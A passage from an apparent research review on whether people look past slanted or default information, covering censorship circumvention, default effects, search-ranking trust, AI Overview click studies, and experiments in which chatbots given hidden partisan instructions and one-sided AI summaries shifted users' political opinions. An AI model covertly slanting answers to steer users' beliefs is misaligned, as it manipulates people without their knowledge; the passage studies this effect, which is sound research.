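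These findings seem to conflict with Chen and Yang's. Their access-only students could also reach everything the firewall blocked, but almost none of them visited foreign news sites. Scale may explain part of the difference, since even a small fraction of several million new VPN users is a lot of people. Chen and Yang also could not see what students read on Twitter or Facebook, where some of the political activity in the Instagram study took place. And the Instagram users had sought out a VPN during large protests in Hong Kong, whereas the students had received theirs as a prize. I expect people who choose a tool to explore more than people who are given one, but neither study tests this directly.

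A crisis can have a similar effect even when no one loses a favourite website. Chang and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*, found that the pandemic led more people to get around the firewall and see politically sensitive material. Under the checking rule, a dangerous new disease raises V, the value of being right, for almost everyone at once. People who lose Instagram already know what they are missing and how much they like it.

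Long-standing censorship gives people neither of these reasons to act. David Yang, who co-wrote the study of the Beijing experiment, told the American Economic Association that a generation of Chinese students had grown up with a blocked internet, and that this could leave them with little demand for foreign information. Many of them found that domestic websites suited them well enough.

Under those conditions, small obstacles can be enough to keep people from censored news. Margaret Roberts (2018), as summarised by Hobbs and Roberts, argues that people are impatient when they consume media, so making information even slightly harder to get can greatly reduce how much of it they consume. The effect is strongest when they don't notice the censorship. If a foreign website is slowed down, for example, a reader who waits ten seconds for a page may blame the connection and go elsewhere, whereas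 a notice from the censor would make the reason clear. This also helps explain why the Chinese government can tolerate a firewall that people can get around, since it only has to stop those who don't much want to.

Roberts's argument and the Beijing experiment are compatible but differ in emphasis. If friction were the whole problem, students given a free tool that ran by default should have read more news than they did. Friction probably matters most to people who are only mildly interested, and even a very small amount was apparently too much for most of the access-only students.

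### From blocked news to slanted answers

The Beijing students who read foreign news generally learned from it and changed their views, but most of those with free access never read it. If users of AI assistants behave the same way, most of those left with a slanted answer will be people who never opened another source, and improving the other sources will do little to help them.

AI users might be even less likely to look for missing information. Fewer than 1% of the Beijing students said at the start that they were unaware of internet censorship in China. They disagreed about how much was missing from their news, but they knew something was, and most still didn't look for it. Someone who reads a fluent answer from an assistant may not suspect that anything is missing. Such an omission is closer to the unnoticed censorship that Roberts considers most effective, while a refusal is more like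 the block on Instagram.

Other differences should make it easier for AI users to seek correction. Most people outside China can reach another source without special software or legal worries. That source is often a search engine or newspaper they have used for years, whereas the students' alternative was a foreign outlet, from a press that Chinese state propaganda had long portrayed as biased. AI users who remember looking things up for themselves also have some idea of what they would find, which the students mostly lacked. That advantage may shrink as more people grow up asking an assistant first.

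The students were given general access to a newspaper and had no particular question in mind. Someone who asks an assistant about a protest already wants to know about it, so they might be more willing to read a second account. But the answer they have just received may satisfy them.

The encouragement is the hardest part of the experiment to apply to AI assistants. It took four paid quizzes to get students to read a newspaper that was already free to them, and nobody pays an assistant's users to look for what it left out. Censorship alone can't explain why people need encouragement, because an experiment with search engines found a similar pattern among people who had no firewall to get around.

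## Do people move away from a default when switching is easy?

Changing the default search engine on a computer takes only a few clicks. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues note in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026) that Google has argued its competition is "only a click away", yet spends about $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and Android devices. That spending is hard to explain if users can leave so easily.

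A default effect is people's tendency to end up with the option that applies if they do nothing. In *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, Vasquez Duque (2025) measures it by comparing what people end up with to what they would pick if asked. By this measure, a default that most people would have chosen anyway has little effect, even if nearly everyone stays with it.

### Why defaults hold

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) discusses three explanations for why people keep defaults. The first is ease: keeping the default saves people the effort of changing it, and perhaps of working out what they want. The second is endorsement, where people take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. The third is endowment, where people treat the default as something they already have and judge the alternatives by what they would lose. For example,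 an employee whose company enrols her in a pension plan may think of leaving as giving up savings, whereas if she had to sign up, she might focus on the pay she would lose by joining.

Some people also stay with a default because they never think about the choice. Vasquez Duque distinguishes this inattention from procrastination, in which people know they have a decision to make but put it off. Making it easier to switch might help procrastinators, but it does nothing for people who aren't thinking about switching.

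The recommendation implied by a default can also backfire. People who distrust whoever set the default may take it as a reason to choose something else. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) cites a study of parents deciding whether their sons should have the HPV vaccine. When vaccination was the default, 52% accepted it, compared with 75% when it was not. The paper also cites a study in which sceptical shoppers moved away from the default settings on products.

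### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 results covering 73,675 people. Each result came from comparing an opt-out version of a choice, in which people got the option unless they declined it, with an opt-in version. The average effect was d = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83.

The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, which describe how much individuals vary. If donations followed a bell curve, a d of 0.68 would mean that the average person in the opt-out group gave more than about 75% of the people in the opt-in group. In studies with a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised uptake by about 27 percentage points on average, enough to raise it from 40% to 67%.

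The results behind that average varied widely. Of the 58 studies, 46 found a significant effect in the expected direction, ten found no significant effect and two found a significant effect in the opposite direction. About 98% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Defaults had more influence on consumer decisions and less on environmental ones. Their effects were also stronger when they worked through endorsement or endowment, but ease did not explain the differences.

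Comparing opt-in with opt-out can also exaggerate how far a default moves people from what they would choose if asked. In a well-known organ donation experiment described by White and colleagues, 82% agreed to donate when donation was the default, 42% when it was not, and 79% when they had to choose for themselves. Almost all of the 40-point gap between the two defaults therefore came from the default of not donating.

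Jachimowicz and colleagues checked whether publication bias had also inflated the average, since studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. They found that, if anything, large effects were missing. Adding the studies that appear to be missing would raise d to 0.80, but they urge caution because such tests are unreliable when results vary this much.

Later work on nudges, a broader group of changes to how people encounter a choice, raised more serious doubts. A 2022 meta-analysis of 447 effects estimated the average effect at d = 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reduced that estimate to 0.04. For nudges that alter the structure of a choice, the category that includes defaults, the estimate was 0.12, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.43, which is too wide to settle whether such nudges work on average.

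Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also found a corrected average effect near zero, but they named defaults as one of the few exceptions. They cite the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues as evidence for this exception, so their paper doesn't support it independently.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the near-zero averages. The methods used to correct for publication bias assume that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average, so they treat a cluster of small positive effects as a sign that matching negative ones went unpublished. If most nudges work slightly and a few work well, those negative studies may never have existed. An analysis without that assumption puts the average positive effect at d = 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. This average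 leaves out nudges that backfired, so it can't be compared directly with the near-zero averages.

So a new default will probably have a smaller effect than 0.68, and where it appears matters more than the average. But some defaults have large effects outside the laboratory. In a study of retirement saving that White and colleagues cite, 86% of new employees joined a plan when enrolment was automatic, compared with 50% when it was not.

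White and colleagues suspected that much of the variation came from how long people had to decide. They asked participants whether to donate a 10-cent bonus to a children's cancer charity, giving some two seconds to decide and others unlimited time. In their largest experiment, with 637 Americans, 66% of those with unlimited time donated when donating was the default and 64% when it was not. Across all their studies, the default changed the donation rate by 45 percentage points under the two-second limit and by about 10 points without the limit.

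Two seconds is barely enough time to click, so some participants may have kept the default because the page moved on. The default effect was indeed larger among people who didn't know about the limit. The employees in the retirement study had plenty of time, but the default still mattered. One difference is that White and colleagues showed every participant the question, whereas an employee can go for months without thinking about a pension, and extra time doesn't help someone who hasn't realised there is a decision to make.

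### The search-engine experiment

Allcott and colleagues tested what happens when people do have to think about their default. In March and April 2024, they recruited American desktop users through Prolific, an online survey panel, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final analysis covers the 1,461 who met the study's criteria and kept the extension for two months. About 96% of them used Google at the start, and the researchers randomly assigned these users to four groups.

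| Group | Google users | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Showed them how to change their bookmarks |
| Active Choice | 149 | Asked which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it |
| Default Change | 136 | Offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, then gave no further instructions |
| Switch Bonus | 1,059 | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for 14 days, then asked them to choose a default |

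Only 1.2% of the Active Choice group switched from Google to Bing, even though they were asked to choose a search engine and given instructions for switching.

In the Switch Bonus group, 58% of those offered $10 switched to Bing. After the two weeks, when they had to choose without payment, 33% of the switchers stayed with Bing. They also rated its quality more than half a standard deviation higher than before. In an exit survey, 66% of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it.

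People who accept $10 to use Bing may dislike it less than most, so the 33% isn't directly comparable with the 1.2%. A fairer comparison includes everyone in each group, even those who turned down the money. In the last week of the experiment, Bing's share of searches was 22% in the Switch Bonus group and 2.5% in the Active Choice group. Both groups had made an unpaid choice of search engine, but only the Switch Bonus group included people who had been paid to use Bing.

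The researchers paid the Default Change group to use Bing for only two days, the shortest period of any group, but this group used it the most afterwards. In total, 81% of the group accepted the $10, and the researchers never asked them to choose a search engine again. Among those who complied, Bing's share of searches fell from 100% to 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months.

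When the researchers asked some of the people who had stayed with Bing why they still used it, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that switching was too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing. The default had therefore kept some people on Bing through inertia and let others find out that they liked it.

### Cost, inattention and mistaken beliefs

Allcott and colleagues use a model to separate these causes. A user leaves the default only if they are paying attention and the alternative seems better by more than the cost of switching. In simplified notation, the share of users who end up with the alternative is

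**(1 − φ) × S(Δ − k)**

where φ is the fraction of people who never consider the choice, Δ is how good the alternative seems compared with the default, and k is the cost of switching, spread over the time someone expects to use the new product. Because tastes differ, the function S converts the result into the share of attentive people who would switch.

The model estimates switching costs by comparing the Active Choice group with the control group. Hardly any more people switched in the Active Choice group, so the estimated cost is negligible, at about $0.004 per two weeks. Inattention explains why more people stayed with Bing in the Default Change group than in the Switch Bonus group, whose members had to choose again. The model estimates that 34% of users are permanently inattentive, with a confidence interval of 20% to 41%, and that the rest have an 82% chance of considering the choice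 in any two-week period.

The difference between the Switch Bonus and Active Choice groups measures the effect of experience with Bing. Before trying Bing, the median Chrome user would have needed $3.20 to use it for two weeks. Afterwards, the figure was $2.99. Even a 21-cent drop could matter because many users were nearly indifferent between Bing and Google. A $1 offer raised Bing's share of searches to 31%. A $25 offer raised it only to 74%, so a sizeable minority strongly preferred Google.

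The researchers then simulated what would happen across the US desktop market if some of these obstacles disappeared.

| Simulated change | Google's share | Benefit per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | – |
| Everyone pays attention and can switch at no cost | 89.1% | $5.47 |
| Everyone knows the true quality of both | 79.7% | $0.32 |
| Both of the above | 75.8% | $5.92 |
| Choice screen in Chrome | 87.6% | $0.07 |
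| Bing as the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | $0.06 |

Google's share rises slightly when everyone pays attention to their choice of search engine, because some users of Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, would move to Google. Correcting beliefs about Bing's quality lowers Google's share by about 9 percentage points. Doing both lowers it by 13 points, more than the two separate effects combined, because many people both underrate Bing and never think about which search engine they use. Either obstacle is enough to keep them from switching, even if Bing is better for them.

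Google's default position works partly by keeping people from trying Bing. Few Google users would choose Bing if asked today, but more would if they had used it for a while. Most people already know Google, so Bing users provide a useful contrast. About 14% of them switched to Google when asked to choose, and being paid to use Google for two weeks made no detectable difference to how many stayed with it. The comparison is rough because only 65 Bing users took part.

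Many Google users seem to have underestimated Bing, which they had hardly used, much as the Beijing students underestimated foreign news. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that users may instead have simply got accustomed to Bing. Both explanations lead to almost the same predicted market shares. The difference matters more for slanted answers, because someone who gets used to a different assistant hasn't necessarily learned that it is more accurate.

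### When the product gets worse

Allcott and colleagues also secretly made Bing worse for half of the Google users in the $10 Switch Bonus group. The extension reversed the order of the ordinary results on each Bing page, so the least relevant links came first. The share of searches in which people clicked the top link fell by about 15 percentage points, from roughly 24%.

The people affected noticed a difference in quality. On a scale from −2 to 2, their overall rating of Bing compared with Google was 0.37 points lower than it would otherwise have been. But the researchers detected no significant change in Bing use. They estimated that its share of searches fell by 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9. This is consistent with no effect, but also with a fall of up to 9 points, so the experiment can't show that users didn't care.

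People still rated the worsened Bing slightly higher than they had rated Bing before trying it. Many Google users had apparently expected Bing to be about that bad, which may be one reason the poor ranking didn't make them leave. Reversing the order also left every link on the page, so a persistent user could still find the right one.

This is only weak evidence that users will punish a provider for a decline in quality, even one they can notice. Slant is usually harder to notice than badly ordered links, but users who did notice it might object more strongly.

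### Choice screens in Europe

European regulators have tried active choice on a much larger scale. In 2009, the European Union ordered Microsoft to show Windows users a choice screen listing several web browsers. Internet Explorer was losing users all over the world, and Vasquez Duque estimates that the screen itself reduced its market share by only about 2 percentage points. Officials nonetheless treated the screen as a success for years.

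*Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) found that a later screen asking Android users in Europe to choose a search engine lowered Google's share by less than 1 percentage point. The Digital Markets Act, which took effect for the largest technology companies in March 2024, requires similar screens for search engines, browsers and virtual assistants. Vasquez Duque estimates that the Act lowered Google Search's market share by less than 1% and Chrome's by less than 2.5%.

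Decarolis and colleagues found much larger effects, of more than 10 percentage points, in Russia and Turkey, but neither case shows that a choice screen alone would have effects that large. Russia also ended Google's exclusive deals with phone makers, and its screen offered only two alternatives, including Yandex, a well-known domestic search engine. Turkey had no choice screen. It stopped Google from requiring or paying for exclusive placement, and many users moved because Huawei then made Yandex the default on its phones.

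Decarolis and colleagues attribute some of the differences to how many users each intervention reached. But in the American experiment, everyone in the Active Choice group had to choose and hardly any switched, so limited reach is unlikely to be the only reason for the small European effects.

Allcott and colleagues suggest showing the choice screen after people have used the alternative for a while. In their simulation, two weeks of Bing followed by a choice lowers Google's share by about 15 percentage points and leaves users no worse off on average. Making Bing the permanent default lowers it by 39 points but would leave many inattentive people with a product they dislike. The delayed screen would be difficult to introduce, and nobody has tested it in a real market.

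It's also uncertain how well the American results apply to phones, where changing a default may take more effort. In *Competition by Design*, Kandula, Cohney and Mayer (2026) doubt that results from desktop users carry over to phones. They designed an experiment with 15 conditions to compare desktop computers with iPhones. In one condition, their software sets DuckDuckGo as the phone's default. The participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment were also younger and better educated than the average American adult, and people who take surveys for money may respond more readily to a $10 offer.

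### A default product is not a default belief

Most people who stayed with Google wanted to use it. In the initial survey, 61% of Google users said it was a lot better than Bing, while 1.3% said the reverse. In the simulation, Google keeps about three-quarters of the market even with every obstacle removed. Likewise, someone who reads an assistant's answer and looks no further may have received a good answer, so we can't tell from the number of people who stop there how many would have wanted something different.

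The experiment measured which search engine people used, not whether their beliefs changed as a result. Someone can use Bing out of habit and still distrust many of its results, or switch to Google and read the same newspaper as before.

Switching search engines takes negligible effort per search, because people do it once and benefit every time they search. Checking an assistant's answers takes more effort overall because it has to be done for each question.

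People may also learn less from experience about slant than about search quality. After two weeks with Bing, users knew whether it usually found what they were looking for, but people may never notice what an assistant leaves out.

Some of the reasons people keep defaults could still apply to answers. A single answer may seem like a recommendation, and the first account someone reads may become the standard by which they judge the next. Studies of defaults don't test this, because their participants choose between options rather than judge whether a claim is true. Inattention seems more likely to apply to answers. The people in the search experiment used a search engine about 11 times a day, and by the model's estimate a third of them never considered switching.

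## Do people look past the first answer a search gives them?

People choose a default search engine once, but they decide after every result whether to keep looking. Economists explain that decision in two ways, which differ on how much it helps to make other sources easier to consult.

In one account, people stop when the expected gain from another look falls below its cost. The economist George Stigler used the example of shopping for a second-hand car, and the rule for when to check an answer (p × V > c) follows the same logic. Suppose the sources on a topic are equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 100, and opening one costs a reader the equivalent of 2 points. If the reader already has an answer of quality z, one more look will add, on average,

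**(100 − z)² / 200**

points. That equals 2 when z is 80, so the reader stops at the first source that scores at least 80. If opening a source cost only half a point, the reader would hold out for 90.

Herbert Simon argued in his 1978 Nobel lecture that people usually can't make this calculation, because they don't know what else they might find or what it would be worth. Instead, they set a standard for how good an option they should be able to get, and take the first one that meets it. Simon called this satisficing, a term he had introduced in 1955, according to *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022). The standard can change over time, rising when good options are plentiful and falling when they are scarce.

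In Stigler's account, people become pickier when sources are easier to check, so they look further. A satisficer stops at a good enough answer, however easy the next source is to check. In both accounts, though, readers can only go by how good an answer seems. If a slanted answer seems to a reader to deserve 90 out of 100, the reader stops searching, even if an expert would give it 50.

### Trust in the top result

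For *In Google we trust* (2007), Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues tracked American college students' eye movements during ten search tasks. Without telling the students, the researchers swapped Google's top two results for one group and reversed all ten for another, while a third group saw the normal order. Students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the descriptions were less relevant to the task. Those given a worse order examined the page more carefully but still did less well on the tasks.

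Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 students in Germany (*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*). In the normal order, the top result got about 80% of first clicks. In the reversed order, students spent 38 seconds on the page instead of 17, and about half of their first clicks went to Google's best result, now at the bottom. Position influenced where students looked more than relevance did, but relevance mattered more for what they clicked.

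This result is more encouraging than the original, but it comes from a very small group, mostly students of library and information science. They also rated the relevance of the results after each task, so they may have overrated the ones they had just clicked. And the tasks were easy to judge. A student looking for the homepage of a Hamburg zoo can see at once that a link leads somewhere else, but it is harder to see that an account of a protest is slanted.

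Position still affects what people click in everyday searches. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) collected about 57,000 searches from more than 80 people who installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their results. Moving Google's first result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. The result itself was the same, so its relevance can't explain the drop.

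*Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) discusses two reasons why people click near the top. They may be satisficing, or settling for a good enough result to save the effort of reading further, or they may take a high rank as a sign that a source is reliable. An economic study by Glick, Seabright and colleagues found evidence of both limited attention and trust, but concluded that rank influences clicks mainly because people extend their trust in the search engine to the websites it ranks highly.

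Much of that trust is reasonable. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025) argues that most searches are for simple facts, such as the capital of Kentucky, which the top result gets right. People learn to rely on the top result, and still do so when a question has no single right answer. In the same way, users could come to trust an assistant's slanted political answers because it is good at facts.

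### When the whole list is slanted

Looking past the first result doesn't help much if the next few favour the same side. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) report five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India. Undecided voters researched the candidates on a mock search engine. Rankings that favoured one candidate shifted voting preferences towards that candidate by 20% or more, and by far more in some demographic groups. The researchers could also disguise the bias so that participants showed no awareness of it.

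In the experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, 8.6% recognised the bias, and on average they moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (2024) suggests that people may have too much faith in computers. Another possibility is that the people who noticed the bias had read more of the biased results. The experiment didn't assign people to notice the bias, so this comparison can't show whether noticing it caused the larger shift.

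The 2024 paper is a close replication and cites many earlier replications, but it comes from Epstein's group, so it isn't an independent test. The experiments measured what people said right after one session on an unfamiliar search engine. Voters in a real campaign hear from the other side in advertisements, news reports and arguments with relatives, and the effect might fade before they vote.

These participants did a fair amount of looking, but the list they searched was slanted. In a later experiment of the same kind, *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022), people who saw only biased results opened an average of 4.25 of them and spent about four minutes searching. Support for the favoured candidate still rose by 44.1%.

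Another group in that experiment saw an answer box above the same results. They opened 3.35 results on average, 21% fewer than the group without the box. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 48.7%, which is not significantly different from the 44.1% rise in the group without the box, so the clearest effect of the box was that people read less.

### Clicks on pages with an AI summary

Google now puts an AI summary, which it calls an AI Overview, above many of its results. The summary is typically a paragraph long and cites several sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the browsing records of 900 American adults, who made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. About 18% of those searches produced a summary.

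People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on only 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session more often after seeing a page with a summary (26%) than after seeing one without (16%).

These figures don't show that summaries caused people to click less, because Google doesn't add summaries at random. Only 8% of searches of one or two words produced a summary, compared with 53% of searches of ten words or more and 60% of those starting with a question word. Someone who types the name of their bank wants to visit its website and will click whatever else is on the page, whereas a person asking how long to boil an egg might have read the answer in the preview text and left, even without a summary.

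In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Pew's Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) later tried to allow for this by adjusting for the length and wording of each search and for each person's general tendency to click. The gap remained, but they still make no causal claim. Two searches with the same number of words can come from people who want very different things.

Google objected that the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset that is not representative of Search traffic", according to PPC Land (2025), a marketing news site. The company said it had seen no significant drop in total traffic to websites. Summaries could still reduce clicks per search without lowering total traffic if people search more often.

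A weakness of the method is that Pew reran the searches in April instead of recording the pages people saw in March. A summary may have appeared on one version of a page but not the other. Pew would also have missed clicks on links that had dropped off the first page by April.

### An experiment that hid the summaries

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided these problems by randomising who saw the summaries. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer installed a browser extension for two weeks. For 396 of them, Google looked as usual. For another 374, the extension removed each summary as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. The remaining 295 were sent to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, whenever they searched.

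More than 95% of the people in the first two groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure, so knowing what the researchers were studying is unlikely to have affected how much they clicked.

Google produced a summary for about 41% of searches. On those searches, people averaged 0.37 clicks to outside websites per search when they could see the summary and 0.62 when the extension hid it, according to PPC Land's 2026 report on the revised paper. Agarwal and Sen put the fall at 39.8%. The share of searches with no outside click was 54% without the summary and 73% with it, a relative rise of 34.5%. Clicks on ads did not change.

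When a search produced no summary, the extension changed nothing and the two groups clicked about equally often, so some other difference between the groups is unlikely to explain the result. The effect came almost entirely from summaries at the top of the page. However, Google chose where to put the summaries, so the searches with lower summaries may also have been of a different kind.

Summaries had a larger effect on people who were comfortable using AI tools. The effect did not differ significantly with people's trust in AI-generated information, so even users who doubt AI may stop at its answer. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference.

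Summaries seem to replace few careful comparisons of sources. With summaries hidden, 54% of searches led to no outside website. The other 46% led to an average of about 1.3 outside clicks each (0.62 divided by 0.46), so most people who clicked probably opened a single page. In about 19 searches out of 100, the summary replaced a visit to a website, usually just one, which might have had a slant of its own.

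People who clicked with summaries hidden stayed on the websites about as long as people who clicked with summaries shown, and were no more likely to go straight back, so the visits lost to summaries were not obviously worthless. Google has said that summaries lead to higher-quality clicks, which would make sense if they mainly removed visits that people quickly abandoned, but these results don't show that pattern.

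People didn't seem to make up for the lost clicks by searching more, either. In the April draft, users who could see summaries made about 98 searches in two weeks, roughly five more than those who couldn't. The margin of error runs from 12 fewer to 22 more.

At the end, both groups gave Google almost identical ratings for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. Agarwal and Sen conclude that summaries take traffic from publishers without measurably improving search for users. That conclusion may underrate the summaries, because people were rating Google as a whole, after years of using it, and most of their searches had no summary to remove. Such a survey might miss a small benefit, such as a summary saving someone twenty seconds.

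The same ratings are less encouraging about whether users will seek correction. People who saw summaries visited fewer websites and didn't feel any worse informed. If they missed anything important, they showed no sign of noticing.

AI Mode is the closest of the three conditions to using an assistant. People who stayed with it made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.53 in the ordinary group, but rated their satisfaction more than a point lower on a five-point scale. Many participants dropped out or installed other extensions to get around it. Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory because the people who remained were probably those who minded it least. Still, the dropouts show that some users will make a real effort to escape a default they notice and dislike.

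### When no click means a good answer

*Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* (UCLA Anderson Review, 2026) cites an analysis that found as many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a website. This is bad for publishers, but someone who wanted to know when a shop closes and read the answer on the results page loses nothing by not clicking.

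Search engineers call a search that succeeds without a click "good abandonment". For *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges at Microsoft reviewed recordings of search sessions and decided whether each search had succeeded. They judged that 53.2% of the 1,895 searches without a click were successful and that 6.5% of the 5,009 searches with a click were unsuccessful. These are not the rates for all searches, because the sample deliberately included extra sessions that were difficult to interpret.

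The study makes a good case against treating every search without a click as a failure. But the judges inferred success from behaviour, such as whether someone read the page and didn't rephrase the question. Someone who read a slanted summary, believed it and left would look satisfied, and in a sense they would be, since they would think they had their answer.

People don't always stop at an AI answer. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 37,561 readers who used the search function on *The Washington Post*'s website in late 2024. Some saw only a list of articles, while others also saw an AI answer above the list that cited up to five *Post* articles.

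With the AI answer, the share of searches followed by a click on an ordinary result fell by 21 percentage points. But the share followed by a click on a cited article rose by 14 points, and the share followed by another search, with no article opened, rose by 11. In both groups, about 21% of searches ended the visit. Readers opened fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they read 6% more articles overall.

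This is the best evidence that an AI answer can lead people to read more about a subject. It may not hold for Google, where Pew found that people hardly ever opened the cited sources. People searching a newspaper's website have probably come to read articles, and many are still following the news when the answer appears. The extra reading also came only from the *Post*, so it could fill gaps in the summary but was unlikely to correct a slant in the paper's own coverage.

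### What clicks reveal about correction-seeking

In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 27% of searches with a summary led to an outside website, so at most that share can have involved checking the summary against a website opened from the results. The true share is probably much lower, because people also click to buy something, watch a video or read the rest of a story.

The upper limit doesn't include other ways of checking an answer. A user might search again, ask a second assistant or ask a friend, and a count of clicks on one page would miss all of these.

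Click rates also depend heavily on how researchers count them. On pages without a summary, Pew recorded clicks on 15% of visits, while about half of such searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment led to an outside click. Pew looked only at the next page someone visited and compared it with results collected later, which probably explains part of the gap. The two studies also covered different people and devices. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) found that clicks are "informative but biased", because they indicate fairly well which of two results people prefer but not how good either one is. Similarly, comparisons between randomised groups are more trustworthy here than any single click rate.

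A larger gap is that none of the studies of AI summaries varied how accurate or slanted the summary was. The studies show that people click less after reading a summary, but this would also happen if people could tell good answers from bad and most answers were good. To find out whether users look further when they need to, researchers have to give some people a slanted answer and others a fair one.

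## Do slanted AI answers change what people believe?

Since 2024, several teams have given some people a slanted AI answer and others a more balanced one, then compared their opinions. People's opinions usually shifted towards the answer they had received. They shifted most when the researchers made people discuss the subject, and hardly changed when people encountered the slant only through ordinary use.

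### Chatbots with a hidden side

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to do two tasks with a chatbot. They randomly assigned each person a liberal, conservative or neutral version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They created the slanted versions by adding hidden instructions to every message, and told participants about the possible bias only at the end.

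The first task covered obscure political subjects, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder, and the Lacey Act of 1900, a US wildlife law. People rated their support on a seven-point scale, sent the chatbot at least three messages, and then rated their support again. About 81% began by asking what the subject was.

The table compares their changes of opinion with those of people who used the neutral version. Positive numbers are shifts in a conservative direction.

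| Participants and subject | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, subjects conservatives usually support | −0.85 | 0.98 |
| Republicans, subjects conservatives usually support | −0.79 | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Democrats, subjects liberals usually support | 0.01 (not significant) | 1.44 |
| Republicans, subjects liberals usually support | 0.20 (not significant) | 1.42 |

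These numbers are log-odds, not points on the opinion scale. A value of 1.42 means the odds of a more conservative shift were about four times as high as with the neutral version.

The slanted versions moved even people from the opposing party. Democrats who talked to the conservative version became more conservative on both kinds of subject. Republicans who talked to the liberal version became more liberal on the subjects conservatives usually support. On the subjects liberals usually support, the liberal version had no detectable effect beyond that of the neutral one. Fisher and colleagues suggest that the neutral version had already moved people to the left on those subjects. If so, it was a poor baseline for measuring slant on them.

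In the second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and submitted a final budget. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot moved about 8 percentage points of the budget from education and welfare to public safety and veterans' services. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot moved about 8 points the other way, including a 6.6-point cut to public safety (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 9.3). These are changes from people's first proposals, so they include any shift the neutral chatbot would also have caused.

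Nearly half the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, so this task was closer to taking advice than to looking something up. The slanted versions used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one, but the conservative version emphasised citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasised equity and vulnerable residents.

About 54% of the people who used a slanted version of the AI recognised afterwards that it was biased. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that these people's views had shifted less than the views of those who didn't recognise the bias, but they caution that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

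### A one-sided summary above two-sided results

Unlike a chatbot's answer, an AI summary on a search page appears alongside other sources. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested whether those other sources cancel out a slanted summary. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed twelve results on its topic, with four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Some pages also had a 100-word AI summary, at the top or in the middle, that covered only the benefits or only the harms.

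Adding a summary of the benefits to a page of results made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable on a six-point scale (about 0.25 standard deviations), and adding a summary of the harms made them 0.40 points less favourable (about 0.27 standard deviations). People who saw opposite summaries ended up almost 0.8 points apart, although the results on their pages were the same.

Summaries of harms also shifted people's intentions and policy support by a little over 0.2 standard deviations. Summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either.

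Attitudes moved further when the summary was at the top than when it was in the middle, by 0.26 points for harms and 0.15 for benefits, though the second difference could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues think people may judge later information against what they read first, or remember what they read first better. But judging from the averages, a summary in the middle still moved attitudes by roughly 0.3 points, so position explains only part of the effect. Position made no detectable difference to intentions or policy support.

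The summaries contained only information that was also in the results, so their extra influence came from selection and repetition. They shifted people's views even though the other side was on the page. But people may have skimmed the page, since the typical participant finished the whole study, including the questionnaire, in under five minutes.

Participants also couldn't click on any of the results. On a real page they could have read further, though Chapekis and colleagues found that people rarely click on a summary's sources.

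Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who said they knew little about the subject and on people who generally trusted AI. The pattern was less consistent for summaries of harms.

### When nobody tells the model to take a side

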